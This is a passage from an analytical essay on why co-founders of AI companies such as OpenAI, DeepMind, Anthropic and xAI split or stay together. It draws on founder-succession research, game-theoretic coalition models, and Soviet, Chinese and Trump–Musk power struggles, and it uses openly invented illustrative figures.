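DeepMind is a less certain case of stability than it was a year ago. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes upbeat memos from all three men. In his memo, reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, Pichai says that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI.

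Three DeepMind engineers gave Fortune (2026) a different account. They said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence because it no longer had its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Both accounts may be accurate, since Hassabis could have wanted a different job while Google was glad to bring the laboratory closer. Without evidence that anyone pushed him, his move does not count as a leadership split, but it does complete what Google began when it turned down the founders' request for independence.

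Several well-known researchers left Google in the same months. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. They weakened Google by leaving, but none of them had the power to remove Pichai or Hassabis.

Nobody can remove Zuckerberg at Meta either. The brokerage Webull puts his share of the votes at about 60%, held through the ten-vote shares described earlier. This makes Meta's leadership stable, but it is not evidence about whether people who share power stay together, because Zuckerberg does not share it. Musk's position is similar at xAI, where all the other co-founders left.

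### How often ordinary founders part

Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied how founders lose control of their companies, looking at more than 200 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Connecticut Innovations' *How to Ensure the Success of Your Company* reports that after three years, half of the founders who had started as chief executive no longer had the job, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it first sold shares to the public. *How (and Why) These 3 CEOs Replaced Themselves* (Patel, 2017) cites Wasserman's finding that four out of five founders are forced out as chief executive.

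Wasserman (2003), in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, examined the first change of chief executive from a founder to a successor. In a 2024 STVP talk, *When Founders Are Replaced*, he points out that founders celebrate finishing their first product or raising money, though both make them more likely to lose their job. A company with a finished product needs somebody who can sell it, and each new group of investors usually wants seats on the board. The link between success and replacement is less clear when success means rising sales instead of more fundraising.

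Wasserman later described how founders must choose between keeping control and growing their companies, because the people who have the money and skills they need want a share of control in return. *The throne vs. the kingdom* found that, in a sample of 6,130 American start-ups, companies were significantly less valuable when their founders were still chief executive or controlled the board. Investors may demand more control of the most promising companies, so this does not prove that founders damage their companies by staying in charge.

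This research explains much of Musk's fight with the other OpenAI founders, who needed his money, without reference to AGI. AI laboratories need more outside capital than almost any other kind of start-up, so Wasserman would predict unusually bitter fights over control of them even if they made an ordinary product.

His figures need care as a base rate for splits, because a founder who is replaced as chief executive may happily stay on as chairman. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* also warns that companies with venture capital, like those he studied, are better financed and more likely to grow than the average new business, and that findings about them may not hold elsewhere. This matters less here, because AI companies belong to the same ambitious minority. A bigger problem is that the founders of leading AI companies have negotiated far more voting power than most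 founders could in 2000.

AI founders have done well by Wasserman's measure. Fewer than a quarter of the founders in his sample were still chief executive when their companies went public, but Amodei was still running Anthropic when it went public almost six years after its founding. Hassabis ran DeepMind for 16 years, and Altman lost his job for less than a week.

AI companies look more fragile when one counts co-founders. Roughly 40% of founders leave before their start-up goes public, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. If each of Anthropic's seven had independently faced that risk, the chance of all seven staying would have been 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3%. At xAI, the chance of all eleven of Musk's co-founders leaving would have been 0.4 to the eleventh power, or about one in 24,000. (xAI never went public by itself, so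 this is only a rough comparison.)

Both outcomes happened in the same industry within a few years. That would be very strange if founders decided independently whether to leave, so evidently they do not. Founders of one company share investors, a boss and the company's fortunes, so when one leaves others often follow, and when the company does well they all have reason to stay. The eleven departures from xAI are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to eleven.

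Rival companies founded by former employees, which economists call spinoffs, are also common. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviewed evidence from several industries and found that disagreements often played a central role in spinoffs. This is hard to explain in theory, the paper notes, because two rational colleagues who start from the same assumptions and share their conclusions should treat each other's views as evidence and eventually agree. A theory of spinoffs therefore has to explain why colleagues still disagree after talking.

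*Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) presents a theory in which employees who disagree with their firm's strategy resign and start their own companies. They think the firm is wasting an opportunity that they could make better use of themselves. Amodei gave nearly the same explanation for leaving OpenAI.

In *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) tested a similar theory on every company that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. He traced the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early firms whose employees left to found others nearby. Spinoffs made up about 18% of new car companies over roughly the same period. A few leading firms were therefore repeatedly producing their own competitors long before OpenAI did so in AI.

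The classic case is from the semiconductor industry. In 1957 eight researchers at William Shockley's laboratory in California could no longer bear his management and asked his backer, Arnold Beckman, to replace him. Beckman kept Shockley, so they left together and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, after Fairchild's parent company passed over Noyce for its top job. A year later Jerry Sanders co-founded the chip maker AMD after Fairchild's new management had dismissed him.

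The split among Shockley's researchers resembles most of the OpenAI story. Talented staff tried to remove a leader they distrusted, failed, and found an investor to back a competitor, which later lost staff too. They were also working on a technology that would change the world. But they were quarrelling over a difficult boss, and nobody involved seems to have feared that the winner might become a dictator.

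### What six splits are worth

None of these studies gives the rate at which joint leaders of comparable companies openly split, which is essential to the argument, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a company's leaders have an 80% chance of splitting if rivalry over control of AI adds to the usual causes, and a 60% chance if it does not. Each split then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33.

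Six independent splits would be fairly good evidence that AI control adds rivalry. Their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.33 to the sixth power, or about 5.6, which would raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 85%.

But the well-known splits are far from independent. Three happened at OpenAI, and people who had left OpenAI founded both Thinking Machines and xAI. If this overlap means the six splits should count as only two independent ones, the combined ratio falls to 1.8, and the same person ends at 64%. Counting all six at full weight would be wrong, though the choice of two is a judgement.

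On the same invented figures, the chance of no split is 20% with the extra rivalry and 40% without it, so a stable company has a ratio of 0.5 and halves the odds that AI adds rivalry. Anthropic alone would lower 1.8 to 0.9, and the person who began at even odds would end up slightly below them. This calculation treats Anthropic as independent of OpenAI, which it is not. Meta would not change the odds, because Zuckerberg's votes prevent a contest whether or not AI adds rivalry, so its ratio is 1.

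The 60% figure may also be too low. Wasserman's research suggests that needing enormous sums of money makes fights over control more likely. If so, a fair comparison is with other start-ups that need as much money, whose rate might be 75%. Each split would then have a ratio of only 1.07, and two splits would move someone from even odds to 53%. Most of the apparent effect of AI would be due to the need for capital.

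### What the public record leaves out

Selection effects alone can produce a similar gap. Suppose six of ten companies split and AI has no influence on any of them. Reporters cover all six splits because a split makes a good story, but only two of the four peaceful companies get enough attention to be added to the list. An observer would count six splits among eight companies and might conclude that AI had raised the rate from 60% to 75%.

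The imbalance is greater for documents than for counts. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's papers public, but DeepMind's negotiations with Google never reached a court, and outsiders know about them largely from press reports. Microsoft and OpenAI never published their 2023 agreement, and the public learned its definition of AGI only because The Information obtained documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

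Companies that did not split also get to describe their own cultures. Anthropic's claim to a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture comes from a prospectus written to sell shares, though securities law punishes false statements in such documents. A lawsuit among its founders might uncover arguments as bitter as OpenAI's, or it might uncover very little.

Hidden evidence could change the rate of splits. The rate would fall if it showed that some people who fought over AI control settled quietly and stayed together, and rise if it showed that some seemingly friendly departures were removals. Hassabis's change of job is the most important case to watch, since one internal email could show whether he chose it.

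### Whether AI companies are just start-ups

The people involved in splits at AI companies wrote about control of AI itself, which founders of ordinary software companies do not do. This is the usual reply to sceptics who might use Fairchild and Wasserman's figures to argue that AI companies are ordinary start-ups with higher costs, and that their splits are not evidence about AI. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman warned of a dictatorship. DeepMind's founders argued that one company should not hold such powerful technology. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract whose terms depended on the arrival of AGI, and Anthropic gave a majority of its board seats to a trust because it expected its decisions to have consequences far beyond the company.

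The reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection because people did dispute control of AI, and in some cases they designed companies and contracts around it.

The evidence does not show that concern about who controls AI made these founding groups more likely to split. DeepMind's founders had that concern and lost the argument, yet Hassabis went on working for Google for years afterwards. Anthropic's founders have it as strongly as anyone, and it may help keep them together, since people who believe they are protecting the world from a dangerous technology have a reason to forgive one another's faults. When Microsoft and OpenAI had to define AGI, they used a profit figure and later removed the clause, much as two ordinary companies would handle an awkward term in a supply contract.

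A worry found both in groups that split and in groups that stayed together can explain what their members argued about. Explaining why some members left also requires knowing who held the votes, who could raise money elsewhere, and whether what they wanted could be shared.

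## Formal models of power sharing in small groups

Game theorists have studied when a few people who share power will stay at peace. In their models, each member has a known amount of power, and nobody outside the group can enforce promises between members. The models do not include companies or AI, but they isolate one cause of splits, the wish for a larger share, and show when that wish alone is enough to break up a group.

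### When the stronger side always wins

The best-known model is in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006). Any group of members with more combined power than the rest can expel the others and divide what they had. The remaining members can then do the same to one another, because no one can make a binding promise not to. Everyone knows this and anticipates the final outcome.

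A pair is unstable in this model unless its members are exactly equal, since the stronger one expels the weaker. A group of three can be stable. Suppose its members hold 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 of the power. Any two have enough power to expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker partner can't trust the stronger one not to do this, and so refuses to join. Every possible alliance has a weaker partner, so nobody attacks. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

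Larger groups can be stable for the same reason. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four members with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members have 21 together and could expel the strongest. They don't, because the member with 11 would then outweigh the other two, who have 10 together. The strongest member can't find an ally to expel anyone else either, because once any of the others is gone, he outweighs the remaining members combined.

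This peace depends on the members having unequal power. If their powers are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the two weaker members can expel the strongest. Neither can then expel the other, so each ends up with half the power instead of 0.30. If one of the two were even slightly weaker, it would refuse to join the expulsion, because the other could then expel it.

### When the weaker side can win

Polborn and Polborn keep most of this model but make the result of a fight uncertain. Attackers with combined power *a* beat defenders with combined power *d* with probability

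a^α / (a^α + d^α)

The exponent α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. At α = 1, a side with 60% of the power wins 60% of the time. At α = 2, it wins 69% of the time, and at very high values it almost always wins, as in the older model. Members receive benefits in proportion to their power during peace, while those who lose a fight get nothing and the last survivor gets everything.

A pair is unstable unless α equals 1. When α is above 1, the stronger member's chance of winning is greater than his peacetime share, so he attacks. When α is below 1, this is true of the weaker member, so he attacks instead. Once fighting starts in a group of three, it therefore continues until one person has all the power.

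People may join an attack even though they know this. Take three equal members and set α at 2. Two attackers have twice the power of the third member, so they win with probability 0.8. If they win, they then face each other with even odds. Each attacker therefore expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, compared with 0.33 in peace. Both attackers gain on average, while the third member's expected share falls to 0.20.

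Unequal groups are harder to predict. The table shows what each member of the earlier group can expect from each alliance at α = 2, assuming that the winners keep fighting until one is left.

| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Weakest and middle attack strongest | 0.147 | 0.452 | 0.401 |
| Weakest and strongest attack middle | 0.128 | 0.225 | 0.647 |
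| Middle and strongest attack weakest | 0.059 | 0.355 | 0.586 |

The middle member would most like to attack the strongest with the weakest member's help. The weakest refuses because joining would give him about 0.15, less than the 0.20 he already has, and he refuses to join the strongest for the same reason. But the two strongest members both gain by attacking the weakest. The strongest rises from 0.45 to about 0.59, and the middle member from 0.35 to 0.355. In the older model, the middle member would have refused to join this attack because he would be certain to lose the second fight. Here, his 38% chance of winning that fight is just enough to make joining worthwhile.

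His gain is so small that it disappears if α rises to 2.2, when he expects 0.349. Nobody could measure the balance of power in a real leadership precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The arithmetic shows that a group can break up even when one of the attackers barely gains from it, but it can't be used to predict which real groups will break up.

A higher α makes deals like this one rarer, but it can also let one member force a fight that neither of the others wants. At α = 8, the weakest member would still never agree to attack the strongest. But if the middle member attacks anyway, the weakest has a better chance of surviving both rounds by joining (about 0.9%) than by standing aside (about 0.3%), because if he stands aside he will probably face the strongest alone in the next round. He therefore joins, and the middle member's expected share rises from 0.35 to 0.82.

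Someone may also stand aside while two colleagues fight. Polborn and Polborn give the example of Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus, who shared power in Rome after Julius Caesar's death. In 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian later defeated Antony as well.

Polborn and Polborn find that stable threesomes are rare. There are none when α is below 1 and practically none when it is above 20. In between, a few small sets of power shares are stable, but they change with α, and none of those stable at 1.2 are still stable at 3. These results probably overstate stability, because Polborn and Polborn assume that members compare an attack with lasting peace. A member who expected his colleagues to attack him later would have more reason to attack first.

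### Where the companies differ from the models

The leadership fights at AI companies break most of the models' assumptions, most clearly the assumption that losers end up with nothing. Sutskever, for instance, kept a financial interest in OpenAI.

An example that is not in Polborn and Polborn's paper shows the effect. If there are again three equal members at α = 2, but each loser keeps 0.10, the final winner gets 0.80. An attacker has a 0.4 chance of being that winner and a 0.6 chance of leaving with 0.10, so he expects 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, compared with 0.40 when losers keep nothing. Fighting is therefore slightly less attractive to someone who cares only about the average amount, but still better than the 0.33 he gets in peace.

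Most people also care about risk. Economists often represent caution by taking the square root of each outcome, so that a small gain counts for more to someone who has nothing than to someone who has a lot. Peace then scores 0.58. Fighting to the end scores 0.40 if losers get nothing and 0.55 if they keep 0.10. A cautious member stays at peace in both cases, but only narrowly when losers keep something.

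Cautious attackers, however, would stop after expelling the third member, because keeping half each scores 0.71 and fighting each other scores 0.50. An attack followed by a truce scores 0.57 when losers get nothing, just below the score for peace. When losers keep 0.10, it scores 0.60, and attacking becomes the better choice. Letting losers keep something can therefore move a cautious group from peace to a split that leaves two people in charge instead of one. If company leaders are cautious in this way, their splits would be a poor guide to how often people fall out when losers get nothing.

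Polborn and Polborn reach a related result by making fights destructive, with the greatest damage when the sides are evenly matched. The prospect of that damage can protect two members from each other and thereby endanger a third. In their example, the members hold 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The strongest attacks the weakest, and the middle member stands aside because he knows that a war between him and the strongest would be too destructive for either to start.

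The models also rule out side payments, which companies often make. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, settled their dispute partly by trading cloud contracts for rights to technology. Payments would not necessarily protect the three equal members, though. The threatened member could give one attacker 0.07 to stand down and keep about 0.26, which is better than the 0.20 he expects from a fight. But the recipient would then have about 0.40 and no more power than before. The other two would both gain by attacking him, since each could expect 0.40, so the payment would prevent a fight only if something else stopped that attack.

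In a company, a court may enforce agreements between leaders. A dismissed founder usually keeps his shares because the law protects them, and two companies can sign a contract without trusting each other. But courts protect a leader's property better than his position. Musk's lawsuit could not remove Altman, and Altman returned in November 2023 without a court's help.

Another assumption is that the prize stays the same size no matter who is expelled. This fits a junta living on oil revenue but not a research company, where colleagues produce much of what the leaders are fighting over. That is why the OpenAI staff's threat to resign in 2023 was powerful.

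Finally, members' power never changes between fights in either model. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) drops this assumption. In Luo's model, a ruler sometimes gets the chance to become stronger, which gives the opposition a reason to attack before he does. Whether it attacks depends on whether the ruler can credibly promise to restrain himself. Both sides may be content to stop at any of several levels of power but still fail to settle on one. If each suspects the other's intentions, their suspicion can cause the conflict they fear.

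Luo's model fits OpenAI's board better than the models with fixed power. Replacing Toner with an ally would have made Altman safe from dismissal. If the directors believed he was trying to do this, they had good reason to act in November instead of waiting. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 objection follows the same logic, because they wanted limits in place before Musk had the power to refuse them.

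### Promises that nobody can enforce

The political scientist Milan Svolik separates the problem dictators have with the masses they rule from the problem they have with the elites they rule with. The second arises because a dictator needs powerful allies and must offer them a share of the benefits. No one can hold him to the offer, because an authority strong enough to enforce it would also limit the power that he and his allies want to keep for themselves. Svolik adds that they can always use violence to settle their disputes. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models allies who threaten a coup to deter the dictator from gaining power at their expense. The article distinguishes contested dictatorships, where this threat can still deter him, from established ones, where it no longer can.

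Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, show how quickly a ruler can become much harder to overthrow as his own share of power grows. Suppose a government needs 60% of the power in a country to survive. A ruler who holds 20% must recruit allies with another 40%. A challenger backed by the remaining 40%, which is outside the government, needs allies with 20%, or half of the ruler's coalition, to change sides. If the ruler's own share rises to 30%, he needs allies with only 30%. The challenger still needs 20%, which is now two-thirds of the coalition.

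The threat of rebellion is also a crude deterrent. In Boix and Svolik's model, only the ruler knows how much there is to share, so in a good year he can claim there is nothing and keep everything. His allies cannot distinguish this lie from an honest report of a bad year. To deter him from lying, they have to consider any challenger's offer whenever he reports a bad year, and they sometimes overthrow a ruler who told the truth.

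Regular meetings and agreed rules help by giving the allies information. A council that reviews spending can check the ruler's claim, so its members need to threaten him only when he cheats or refuses to hold the review. Honest rulers last longer, which gives rulers more reason to be honest. The ruler still keeps his promises only because his allies could overthrow him.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose 60% of years are good, the allies' share in a good year is 40% of the benefits, and a rebellion against a ruler who withholds this share succeeds half the time. Under Boix and Svolik's formulas, a ruler without institutions will keep his promises only if he values next year's benefits at least 80% as much as this year's. With institutions, the threshold is 69%. If the chance of a successful rebellion falls to 10%, the thresholds rise to 95% and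 92%, so only an extremely patient ruler would share power, and institutions would make little difference.

Boix and Svolik find some support for their theory in Mexico. In its first four decades of independence, the country had more than 50 presidents, about one every nine months. After 1929, a ruling party gave politicians a regular way to share offices, and a new president took over every six years without violence. The case cannot show how much the party's rules achieved by themselves, because the theory holds that such rules survive only where power is already fairly balanced.

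OpenAI's board in 2023 had regular meetings, voting rules and the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it lacked the information that makes institutions useful in Boix and Svolik's theory. The directors felt unable to rely on what Altman told them, much like allies who cannot tell whether a ruler who reports a bad year is lying. Dismissing him was their only strong punishment, and they could not make it last. Boix and Svolik would expect later directors to have less influence over Altman, even with the same formal rights.

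### What the company record could contradict

In Polborn and Polborn's model, groups of three near-equals are especially fragile because any two can gain by attacking the third. Anthropic is an awkward case for these models because its seven co-founders hold almost equal stakes and have stayed together since they founded the company. The paper covers only groups of three, however, so applying it to Anthropic requires extending the model.

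The older model covers groups of seven, but its answer depends on whether the members are exactly equal in power. If they differ slightly, the group is stable. Groups of four, five or six near-equals are unstable because the three strongest members can expel the rest and then form a stable group. In a group of seven, three are a minority, and any larger alliance would break up after its victory, so its weaker members would refuse to join. If the seven are exactly equal, any four could expel the others and expect an average share of a quarter each instead of a seventh.

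Anthropic's founders have slightly unequal shareholdings and exactly equal votes in Founder LLC, so they fit both descriptions. A theory whose prediction depends on such a small difference can't explain why they stayed together. Four founders can decide how the group votes, but that doesn't let them take the other three's shares. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, suggest a cause that both models leave out. They argue that governments founded by rebels tend to last because leaders and commanders who fought together have reason to trust each other's promises. Most of Anthropic's founders had worked together and taken the risk of leaving OpenAI together.

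Lasting partnerships challenge Polborn and Polborn more directly. The model predicts that if fighting costs nothing, the survivors of a split will turn on one another until one remains. Sutskever did turn on Altman, but more than five years after Musk left, and Altman and Brockman were still leading the company together in 2026. Because the model has no timetable, defenders could always say that the next fight is coming. Making the prediction testable would require a deadline, and eight years after Musk's departure seems fair.

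The models also imply that anyone with more than half the power should expel everyone else at once. Murati, Musk and Zuckerberg apparently all had that much power, but none is known to have expelled all the other leaders. Leaders with this much control seem to keep colleagues who are useful to them, which again suggests that the assumption of a fixed prize is wrong for a company.

Polborn and Polborn's prediction about bystanders is harder to judge. In their model, a third party may help the weaker of two fighters or stand aside, but never helps the stronger, because he would risk being expelled in that fight and, if he survived, would have to face the stronger fighter next. In November 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees sided with Altman. If power means board votes, Altman had none, so the employees helped the weaker side, as the model predicts. If power means the ability to keep the company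 running, Altman was probably already the stronger, and they did what the model rules out. Toner's testimony that Murati waited to see who would win also suggests that some people wanted to join whoever won.

The employees had little reason to fear that Altman would drive them out next, because he gained nothing by doing so. Junta members who help their strongest man are in more danger. To test the prediction on future splits, researchers would have to choose a measure of power before they know who won. Board votes are the easiest measure to record in advance, but a prediction based on them would have been wrong in November 2023.

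## How a state's ruling group differs from a company's leadership

When OpenAI's directors fought Altman in November 2023, everyone involved could expect to keep their money and find another job, whereas a general who loses a power struggle in a dictatorship may lose his freedom or his life. This difference affects both how often a group splits and how badly a split damages its hold on power.

### Seven differences

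The table compares a company's leadership with a ruling group that controls its own courts, police and army. The last two columns give the likely effect of each difference on the ruling group.

| Feature | Company leadership | Ruling group | Likelihood of splits | Damage to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside courts | Judges enforce contracts and share ownership | Members control the judges | Higher | Greater |
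| Freedom to leave | Leavers can found a rival lab | Leavers risk prison or exile | Lower | Greater |
| What losers keep | Usually their shares and careers | Sometimes nothing | Lower, unless members expect an attack | Greater |
| Violence | Extremely rare | Always possible | Unclear | Greater |
| Rules of succession | The board appoints a successor | Rules hold only while powerful members obey them | Higher | Greater |
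| Outside competitors | Competitors hire the losers and take customers | No rival government inside the country | Lower | Smaller |
| Secrecy | Leaks, lawsuits and share prospectuses | Few outsiders hear of quarrels | Unclear | Smaller |

Courts make splits less likely in a company because they can enforce a settlement between its leaders. Nobody can do this for the members of a ruling group, so a truce between them may not last.

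The freedom to leave has the opposite effect on the number of splits. People who are unhappy with a company's leader can resign, and many at AI companies have. A minister who cannot resign safely has good reason to keep his complaints to himself, but if he ever acts on them, he has to remove somebody because he can't leave.

Succession is much easier in a company than in a dictatorship, because directors can appoint a new chief executive in an afternoon. A dictator who names an heir gives that person a motive to remove him early, and gives ambitious officials someone to support. If he names nobody, his death may start a fight over who replaces him. Clear rules reduce both dangers, as long as the most powerful people are willing to follow them.

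Outside competition makes a company's splits more damaging than a state's. Staff and customers of a company in turmoil can go elsewhere within days, as OpenAI's directors discovered. Citizens of a dictatorship can't change governments so easily, so its leaders may quarrel for years without losing control of the country. A threat from abroad can unite those leaders, but foreign money or weapons can also help one faction against another.

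Secrecy also protects a ruling group. In June 1953 the Soviet leaders arrested Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, and waited two weeks before telling the public. By then the struggle was over, so nobody outside could take advantage of it. But secrecy leaves members guessing at their colleagues' plans, which can make them more suspicious than they need to be.

### Why fear can work either way

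The danger of losing everything can keep a ruling group together or make its members attack first, depending mostly on how safe they feel.

In a simple example, a leader values his share of power at 30 when no one is fighting for power, and attacking a colleague gives him an even chance of raising it to 60. If he helps lead a company and would keep 10 after losing, attacking is worth 35 on average, so he attacks even if he trusts everyone. If he belongs to a state's ruling group, he may be shot after losing, which he counts as −100. Attacking is then worth −20 on average, so he leaves his colleagues alone as long as he feels safe.

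But waiting is also dangerous if he thinks his colleagues are about to remove him. With these invented numbers, waiting becomes worse than attacking once he thinks his chance of being removed is above about 38%. A harsher penalty raises this threshold, but never above 50%, because at that point he is as likely to lose by waiting as by attacking.

His colleagues are making the same calculation, so suspicion can spread quickly. Dictators have often provoked coups by trying to weaken powerful allies, who saw what was happening and acted while they still had the means.

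Company leaders are likely to split often and with limited harm, because those who lose a dispute lose little. A ruling group might go years without an open quarrel and then have a very violent one. Scaling the number of splits at AI companies up or down therefore cannot give a rate for ruling groups, which has to come from evidence about states.

### How dictators fall

Svolik collected data on the leaders of dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds of them lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of that group, or a little under half of all the leaders. "Non-constitutional" excludes natural deaths and any exit that followed the country's formal rules, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

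This is strong evidence that dictators should fear the people around them, but it does not measure how often ruling groups split. Some of the insiders were army officers who had troops but no say in governing, so their coups were not quarrels within the ruling group. The count also leaves out every struggle the leader won, even if he destroyed all his colleagues before dying of natural causes.

Leaders can face less restraint after winning a power struggle. After the Second World War, dictators who survived a failed coup tended to gather power quickly at the expense of their allies. Failed assassinations by outsiders and new civil wars had no such effect, which suggests that the leaders were exploiting their colleagues' defeat and not merely reacting to danger. Altman's position also grew stronger after the failed attempt to remove him, though by lawful means.

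Political scientists also distinguish removing a leader from ending a regime, because a coup may replace the leader but leave the rest of the system in place. In December 1981, Argentina's military rulers replaced General Roberto Viola with General Leopoldo Galtieri, and the military continued to govern. By contrast, the Egyptian officers who overthrew King Farouk in 1952 abolished the monarchy the following year.

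Svolik's figures count removed leaders, so they include both leaders replaced by another member of the ruling group and leaders who fell with their regime. People who hope that a group ruling through AI would lose power through infighting need evidence that splits end regimes. Repeated coups in which one member replaced another would show only that the group's membership was unstable.

### The Soviet leadership after Lenin

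Lenin died in January 1924, leaving the Soviet Union to a Politburo of seven men: Stalin, Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. Polborn and Polborn point out that few observers at the time would have picked Stalin as the most powerful. Trotsky had led the Red Army and looked like the natural heir. Stalin was the party's general secretary, a dull-sounding post that let him appoint officials across the country, and those officials had great influence over who voted at party congresses.

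Zinoviev and Kamenev feared Trotsky more than Stalin, so they allied with Stalin. Lenin had left a letter urging the party to remove Stalin as general secretary, but in May 1924 both men argued for keeping him. By the end of 1925 they had changed their minds, and Kamenev told a party congress that Stalin could not unite the leadership. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky took Stalin's side, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. Trotsky allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev the next year, but by then the three together were too weak to defeat Stalin.

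The party expelled all three in late 1927, and the government deported Trotsky in 1929. Stalin then turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, who opposed forcing peasants into collective farms, and drove them from the Politburo by the end of 1930. In less than seven years, the number of members with real influence had fallen from seven to one.

When the seven men began quarrelling in the 1920s, losing seemed to mean a worse job, much as it does in a company. The losers probably did not expect to die. Zinoviev and Kamenev confessed their errors, and in 1928 the party took them back and gave them minor jobs. Stalin had both men shot in 1936. Tomsky killed himself the same year, Stalin had Bukharin and Rykov shot in 1938, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. Because the executions came later, fear of execution cannot explain why the seven fell out so readily.

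This makes the Soviet case more useful to people who cite company splits as evidence, but it also weakens their hope that splits restrain a leader. Soviet leaders who did not think they were fighting for their lives kept helping Stalin against one another, and he imposed the worst penalties only once nobody could stop him.

Stalin's successors made losing a power struggle less dangerous. After he died in March 1953, they executed Beria but then largely stopped killing one another. In June 1957 most of the top leaders voted to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev, the party's first secretary. He appealed to the larger Central Committee, won, and sent one of his opponents, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Mongolia as ambassador. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, he retired on a pension. The regime easily survived the split, and the Communist Party governed for another 27 years.

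### China's collective leadership

China's leaders shared power for about two decades before Xi Jinping came to dominate them. Deng Xiaoping and other Communist Party veterans had suffered under Mao Zedong, who died in 1976, and wanted to prevent another ruler like him. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, though the more powerful job of party general secretary had no such limit. In the 1990s and 2000s a Politburo Standing Committee of seven or nine men divided responsibility for areas such as the economy and internal security. From 2002 an informal rule prevented anyone aged 68 or over from starting a new term on the committee.

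The hardest task for China's system was changing leaders, and it did so twice, when Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002 and when Hu handed it to Xi in 2012. The publisher's description of Svolik's 2012 book on dictatorship gives contemporary China as its example of regular and institutionalised changes of leader.

The group always had some splits. Party veterans forced out General Secretary Hu Yaobang in 1987. They removed his successor, Zhao Ziyang, in 1989 after he opposed using the army against protesters, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Under Jiang and Hu Jintao, the party removed three members of the wider Politburo over corruption allegations, but nobody at the top openly broke with either general secretary.

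Deng may have mattered more than the rules. He had chosen both Jiang and Hu as future leaders, so a member who challenged either of them would have been challenging him too. While he and the other veterans were alive, they could settle the kind of disputes that a company would take to court. When Xi took over, no retired leader had comparable authority.

Xi ended the arrangement without a coup. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee, to life in prison, ending an understanding that men of his rank were safe from prosecution. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary with allies filling the Standing Committee.

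China is good evidence that a small group can govern a powerful state for years without breaking up. It also shows that years of shared rule can end with one person in charge, without a dramatic split that outsiders would notice.

### The break between Trump and Musk

No head of an AI company has belonged to a ruling group of this kind, but Musk came close for a few months. He was the largest donor to Donald Trump's side in the 2024 election and then led the new administration's effort to cut government spending. He left at the end of May 2025 and soon attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill.

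On 5 June Trump wrote that ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies would be an easy way to save money. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell about 14% that day.

Each man could do the other serious harm. Trump could cancel contracts and direct the agencies that regulated Musk's companies. Musk owned a large social media platform, could finance Trump's opponents, and controlled rockets that the government could not quickly replace. Neither man carried out his main threats, which would have hurt both sides. Musk lost the fight over the bill, which Trump signed on 4 July, and the new political party that Musk announced the next day never became significant.

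The two sides have since reconciled. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military technology. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), its co-leaders are Musk; Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. They work under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

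Three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that a federal judge ordered the department to keep the panel's records because she did not think a promise to do so was enough. The lawsuit, which does not name Musk as a defendant, continues.

Musk could attack a president in public, keep his companies and return to favour about a year later because American law protected his property and the government still wanted his rockets. Zinoviev and Kamenev were also allowed back, but they had no independent source of power and stayed only until Stalin decided to remove them.

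### Anthropic and the Defense Department

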